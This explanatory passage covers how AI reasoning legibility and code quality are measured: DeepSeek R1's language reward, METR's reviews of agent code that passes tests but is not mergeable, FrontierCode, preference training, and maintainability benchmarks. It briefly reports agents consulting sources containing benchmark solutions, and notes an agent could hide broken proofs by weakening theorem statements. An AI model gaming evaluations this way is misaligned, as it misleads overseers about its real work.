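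DeepSeek trained R1, the successor to R1-Zero, to produce readable reasoning. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of such reasoning, then added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. If the model answers an English question and 170 of the 200 words in its reasoning are English, the reward is 0.85.

DeepSeek added this number directly to the rest of the reward, so it used a weighted sum rather than a correctness gate. If a correct answer is worth 1 point, the sum is still fairly safe because the language reward can't exceed 1.

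*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward made performance slightly worse. In a separate test of this reward, mathematics scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. The scores of the full models, in percent, show no consistent penalty:

| Benchmark | R1-Zero | R1 after training with the language reward | Final R1 |
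|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 97.3 |
| Chinese mathematics olympiad, 2024 | 88.1 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 75.8 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 50.0 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

The final R1 beats R1-Zero on three of these benchmarks and does worse on the other two, including a drop of more than 9 points on the Chinese olympiad. But R1 had different training data and several more training stages, so the table can't isolate the effect of readability on performance. The separate test is better evidence of that effect, and it showed a small drop.

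The language reward is also a narrow proxy for readability, since reasoning entirely in English can still be rambling or confused. In Bhambri and colleagues' study, the raw reasoning that people found hardest to follow came from R1, which DeepSeek had trained with this reward.

A more dramatic claim about R1 did not hold up. Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that R1, R1-Zero and another model often wrote nonsense phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun of the R1 experiment through a different hosting company. The share of reasoning that a grader model scored 5 or higher for illegibility fell from 34.9 to 0.5 percent, while correct answers rose from 36.6 to 40.5 percent. A faulty installation of R1 had probably caused most of the nonsense in the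 original experiment. Jose agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. The rerun did not include R1-Zero, so it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's account of that model.

### From school arithmetic to Lean

All these experiments used a weaker check than Lean's. A program that marks only the final answer will accept a solution with two mistakes that cancel out. In the problem about Shawna's father, a model could wrongly multiply Aliya's age by 5 to make Shawna 15, then multiply by 3 to get 45, which is the right answer even though Shawna is 9. Lean would reject a proof that stated Shawna's age as 15. Kirchner and colleagues asked their readers to judge the whole solution, so a careful reader would also reject this one, and the study would presumably count the rejection as the reader's mistake.

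The prover–verifier game would also need changes to work in Lean. Its verifier learns to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, but Lean's kernel already rejects wrong proofs, so every proof left to compare is correct. Lee and colleagues' continuation test would be easier to adapt. A designer could cut an accepted proof partway through, have a weaker prover finish it, and check the result with Lean. This might favor proofs that state useful intermediate facts early, although none of these papers tried it.

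Such a test would still miss much of what mathematicians want. A weak model could easily finish ProofOptimizer's proof by 5,041 cases, but nobody would learn from it why the theorem is true. The legible solutions in OpenAI's experiment have a milder form of the same fault. The starting model solved the problem about Shawna's father in two short steps, but after five rounds of the game, the helpful prover began by "calculating" Aliya's age, which the question states. Spelling out every step may help a small verifier or a reader with 45 seconds, but it would slow down anyone who already knows the material.

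Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may not capture everything people want from legibility. They were surprised that training against a small model helped human readers, and they showed this only for school arithmetic. A number theorist reading a new proof wants to know which idea makes it work and where else that idea might apply. An experimenter could test whether a proof conveys this by asking readers to use its method on a related problem, but that would take much longer than 45 seconds and require readers who are far harder to recruit.

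## Code that passes its tests but is not accepted

In software, it soon becomes clear whether others can use a piece of work, because somebody usually has to extend it. But tests are a weaker check than Lean. A test suite compares a program's results on chosen inputs with the expected ones, so it accepts any program that behaves correctly on those inputs, whatever it does on others. When a maintainer rejects a change that passed its tests, the change may contain an error the tests missed, or it may work but be badly written.

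### Changes that maintainers would not merge

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an early comparison of tests with human judgment in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the developers' own tests, which the agent never saw, 38 percent of the time. METR reviewers then examined one attempt at each of 15 tasks and found none that a project could merge without changes. The table shows how many attempts had each kind of fault.

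| Fault | Passed the tests (4 attempts) | Failed the tests (11 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or incomplete | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests of its own | 4 | 10 |
| Poor or missing documentation | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting, linting or type errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems of code quality | 2 | 7 |

Only one of the four passing attempts had a functional error, so most of their faults were ones the tests could not detect. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing attempt mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers spent on a typical task.

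One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a string without splitting emoji and other characters made of several parts. The agent's version passed all 26 tests. But it doesn't use the library's existing function for counting such characters, and it checks the types of its arguments, which the developers' version doesn't. It also handles a count of zero, which can never occur because the code calculates the count as one more than another number.

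A second task shows how two programs can pass the same tests and still behave differently. The function applies a given operation to each element of an array, and the agent's main loop looks like this:

```
for ( i = 0; i < x.length; i++ ) {
    if ( i in x ) {                        // only in the agent's version
        fcn.call( thisArg, x[i], i, x );
    }
}
```

For an array of length 3 whose middle position is empty, the agent's loop applies the operation twice and the developers' loop applies it three times. None of the six tests uses such an array. METR thought the instructions didn't make clear which behavior was right, so a maintainer would have to decide.

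In a larger study, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 265 changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to decide whether a model has fixed each of 500 real issues. Five models released between mid-2024 and autumn 2025 had written the changes. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier.

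METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. Suppose 58 of a model's 100 changes pass the tests and maintainers accept 23. The adjusted figure is 23/0.68, or about 34, which leaves a gap of 24 points instead of 35. In this example, maintainers would reject 41 percent of the passing changes after the adjustment and 60 percent before it. The real average gaps were similar, at 24.2 points with the adjustment and 34.9 without it. METR summarizes its result by saying that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing changes.

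Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not fix the issue or had bugs, and some broke other code. Better tests could have caught both kinds. Other changes worked but were rejected for code quality, because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Claude Opus 4 passed maintainers' review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of its failures were only about quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than Anthropic's models.

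The study was lenient in that maintainers ignored missing tests, a fault in all four passing attempts in the 2025 study. But it gave each model only one attempt, which was strict because people usually revise their changes after review. METR expects better prompting to solve many of the quality problems and doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do.

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI notes that developers write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may require details that are not in the task description. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. Maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one issue.

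### A merge standard with blockers

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present a newer benchmark that is meant to include the maintainer's judgment in the score. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. A maintainer divides the requirements for a task into blockers, which a change must meet to be merged, and other criteria such as readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

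This extends the correctness gate, since a blocker can concern style or scope as well as behavior. In one task, the model had to write a function, `LOG_WARNING`, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and then use it throughout a C++ project. For warnings with several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 kept using the function for the first line only. In simplified form:

```
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n" << "second line\n";   // what the maintainer wants

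LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";                      // what the model wrote
std::cerr     << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text today. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, the model's version will send the first line to the file and the second to the screen. The maintainer required a fix before accepting the code. No test of the current program can detect this kind of brittleness, much as a single run of Lean can't show whether a proof will still work after the next release.

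In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best scores, 51.8 percent on all 150 tasks and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest. Cognition, the company behind the benchmark, sells a coding agent and so has a commercial interest in the subject. It has since revised the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the 1.1 revision gives zero to runs flagged for consulting sources that contain the solution. METR excluded similar runs in 2025, when its agent found some of the original human fixes on GitHub.

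Later models still fall short of such standards. Snorkel AI lists Claude Fable 5.1 among the leaders on Senior SWE-bench, which requires both correctness and taste, with a score of 34.7 percent. Neither this figure nor FrontierCode's separates out failures due to style alone, so they can't be compared directly with METR's.

### Preferences with and without a verifiable best answer

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the method for training a model on code preferences should depend on whether anyone can verify that an answer is the best possible. The paper treats this as possible for correctness, security and the absence of code smells (signs of poor design), but not for efficiency, complexity and conciseness, because a faster or shorter program might always exist.

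The paper compares two training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to make a preferred program more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of programs and widens the gap in likelihood between the preferred program and the other one. DPO's loss is the σ term from ImProver 2's training, without the likelihood term that keeps the preferred output probable.

Yin and colleagues explain the difference with an example. A model writes program A with probability 0.3, B with 0.2 and C with 0.5, and the only training pair prefers A to B. Under perfect training, SFT raises the probability of A to 1. DPO requires only that B become negligible compared with A, so probabilities of 0.2 for A, 0 for B and 0.8 for C would satisfy it just as well. In that case the model has become worse if A is correct and C is wrong, but better than its training data if the goal is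 speed and C is faster than A.

They therefore expected SFT alone to be enough for the first group of preferences, and SFT followed by DPO to work best for the second. One weakness is that the training pair contains no information about C. DPO moves probability toward whatever the model was already more likely to generate, which may not be a better program.

To test the idea, they took competition problems from the APPS collection and gathered 120,833 solutions, written by people and models, that passed the tests. Programs then produced the preference pairs. The checker Pylint flagged suspicious code, known as code smells. One tool measured efficiency by counting processor instructions, and another measured complexity by counting the independent paths through a program (its cyclomatic complexity). The researchers measured conciseness by the number of tokens.

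They trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, including their own combined method. Except for security, which has a separate benchmark, each figure is the percentage of 500 problems for which at least one of five attempts both passed the tests and met the preference.

| Preference | Before | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
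| Correctness | 20.8 | 27.0 | 25.4 | 25.8 | 24.8 |
| Security | 70.2 | 86.8 | 71.9 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| No code smells | 18.0 | 23.6 | 23.0 | 22.6 | 20.0 |
| Efficiency | 18.4 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 18.8 | 19.2 |
| Complexity | 6.6 | 22.8 | 18.6 | 20.4 | 21.8 |
| Conciseness | 11.4 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 18.2 | 19.0 |

The results support the first half of the hypothesis better than the second. For correctness and code smells, adding DPO after SFT did not help any of the six models on this measure. For security, it helped three and hurt three. In the other group, it helped four models on efficiency and four on conciseness, but each efficiency gain was only one or two problems out of 500, and one model lost 13. On complexity, SFT alone was better for five of the six models, so complexity behaved more like the preferences in the first group.

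DPO had the intended effect on style. Among solutions that passed the tests, the share that met the conciseness standard rose for all six models when DPO followed SFT. But some models solved fewer problems, which could cancel the gain. For example, a slightly larger share of Magicoder's correct programs were efficient, but it produced a program that was both correct and efficient for only 18.4 percent of problems, down from 21.0 percent.

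The combined method, Adaptive Preference Optimization (APO), adds the two losses with weights that change during training:

L = α·L(DPO) + (1 − α)·L(SFT).

Here α is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each token of the preferred program. If α is 0.3, SFT gets 70 percent of the weight, and if training raises α to 0.9, DPO gets 90 percent. A developer no longer has to decide which group a preference belongs to. Training on correctness took 219 minutes, compared with 344 for SFT followed by DPO.

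The results for APO are mixed, though Yin and colleagues write that it consistently matches or surpasses the other strategies. In the second group, APO beat SFT followed by DPO in 14 of 18 comparisons. In the first, it never solved more problems than SFT alone, and all six models found clean and correct programs for fewer problems with APO. A developer who cares most about correctness would do better with SFT, which also trained in about half the time.

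### Whether code smells are verifiable

Yin and colleagues' groups differ mainly in whether a metric has a best value that a program can recognize. They don't separate objective preferences from subjective ones. A program can confirm that Pylint reports zero warnings, which is the lowest possible count. It can count tokens just as exactly, but it usually can't confirm that no shorter solution exists.

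A clean Pylint report is also a proxy metric. Pylint applies general rules, while a maintainer may object that a change duplicates a function elsewhere in the project, as the code in METR's string-cutting example did. The fault in the model's `LOG_WARNING` code also depends on the project, in this case on how it might change. Developers could write rules for some of these cases once a maintainer has pointed them out, but passing the existing rules doesn't show that a maintainer would find the code clean.

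Here, correctness can be verified only against the tests, and security only against known kinds of vulnerability. In Lean, correctness would be fully verifiable. Proof length would still be only partly verifiable, since ProofOptimizer can show that one proof is shorter than another but not that it is the shortest.

### Quality over repeated changes

Maintainers object to bad style partly because they expect it to cause trouble later. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote a program and then extended it several times as the requirements grew. The benchmark has 36 such problems, with 196 stages in all. At each stage, the agents saw only the new description and their existing code, not the tests.

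One measure of quality was erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in overly complicated functions. Each function has a mass equal to its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Suppose a program has three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the input | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Print the results | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Do everything else | 15 | 100 | 150 |

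Only the last function exceeds the limit of 10, so erosion is 150/175, or 0.86. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns.

Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, with nearly identical code for each of seven options and no shared helper. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in 473 human-written projects. It rose over time in 53 percent of the human-written projects, but the growth rates are only roughly comparable because each stage adds a whole set of features, while a single human change may be tiny.

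The agents also failed more often at later stages, but those stages may have been harder. The prompt experiment gives some reason to doubt that bad style was the main cause. Instructions to avoid common faults cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, yet the share of stages where its program passed every test fell from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. For most models, the instructions made the code cleaner at the start but didn't slow the later decline.

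*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of inherited code from the difficulty of the task. The study used 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted each later change twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own, with the same task and tests both times.

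Agents succeeded 5.6 percentage points less often when they built on their own work than when they started from the developers' code. But two thirds of the agents' starting versions already failed hidden tests from earlier changes. For example, one agent split a text into lines incorrectly, then reused the faulty logic in the next task and failed. It solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

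The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the next task. Agents then did 2.7 points better on their own code, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.1. In this experiment, undetected errors carried forward and caused later failures, while the agents' style did no measurable harm. But the sequences were short, and the median project had only 1,744 lines of code. Duplication and oversized functions may take longer to cause problems.

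In a third experiment, reported in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) found a drawback even in agent code that passes its tests. They removed the bodies of some functions from real projects, had agents rewrite them, and kept only the rewrites that passed the tests for existing behavior. An agent then tried to resolve an issue involving those functions, starting from either the rewritten version or the original human one.

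Success rates were lower with agent-written code in 12 of 16 model-benchmark combinations, by up to 13.1 points. The usual measures of complexity and length mostly did not explain which tasks went wrong. The best predictors were small differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, the size of the later edit, and the difficulty of the task. The type checks that METR's agent added to the string-cutting function are an example of such a difference in input checking.

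These results conflict less with Pan and colleagues' than they seem to, because differences in input checks are differences in behavior that the existing tests did not cover. Some of the failures may also be weak evidence about maintainability, because the final tests came from the human projects and may have required the human version's behavior in cases that the instructions left open.

None of these experiments measured the effect of style on people, for whom it may matter more. A person may need an hour to safely change a 240-line function that an agent can read in seconds. The author of the code also matters. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined changes in real projects and found that coding agents differed more from each other than from people on several measures of quality and later maintenance.

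### Untested cases and inherited definitions in Lean

A Lean proof covers every case of the theorem it proves. If the theorem is about every whole number n, a proof the kernel accepts establishes it for all of them, whereas a test suite might try only ten. METR's maintainers rejected some changes for functional errors. Leaving aside bugs in the checker, such errors can enter a Lean library only through its statements and definitions. The maintainers' complaints about style and fit apply to Lean proofs too, as Nugent's review of the Grothendieck proof showed.

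The main problem that Pan and colleagues found should also be much smaller in Lean. Their agents left earlier tests failing because the agents could not see those tests. An agent that changes a definition in a Lean library and breaks 40 later proofs will get 40 error messages the next time it compiles the whole library. It could still hide the damage by weakening the theorems' statements, so someone has to make sure the important statements don't change.

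Definitions can differ in cases that no existing theorem covers, much like the input checks in Patel and colleagues' experiment. For example, the degree of the polynomial x² + 1 is 2, but one author may define the degree of the zero polynomial as 0 and another as minus infinity. Every theorem about nonzero polynomials holds under both definitions. Under the first, however, it is false that the degree of a product is the sum of the degrees for all polynomials with integer coefficients, because 0 times x has degree 0 while the sum is 1. The earlier proofs are correct, but the first definition makes this new theorem harder to state.

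Correct proofs also need maintenance, because new versions of Lean and Mathlib can break them. Pan and colleagues' paired design could measure how much poor design in a formal library hinders later proofs. An agent would prove the same later theorem twice, once from human-written files and once from files that agents had built up over many earlier theorems. Because both sets of files would compile, any difference in success or the amount of computation would have to come from their definitions, the generality of their lemmas or their organization.
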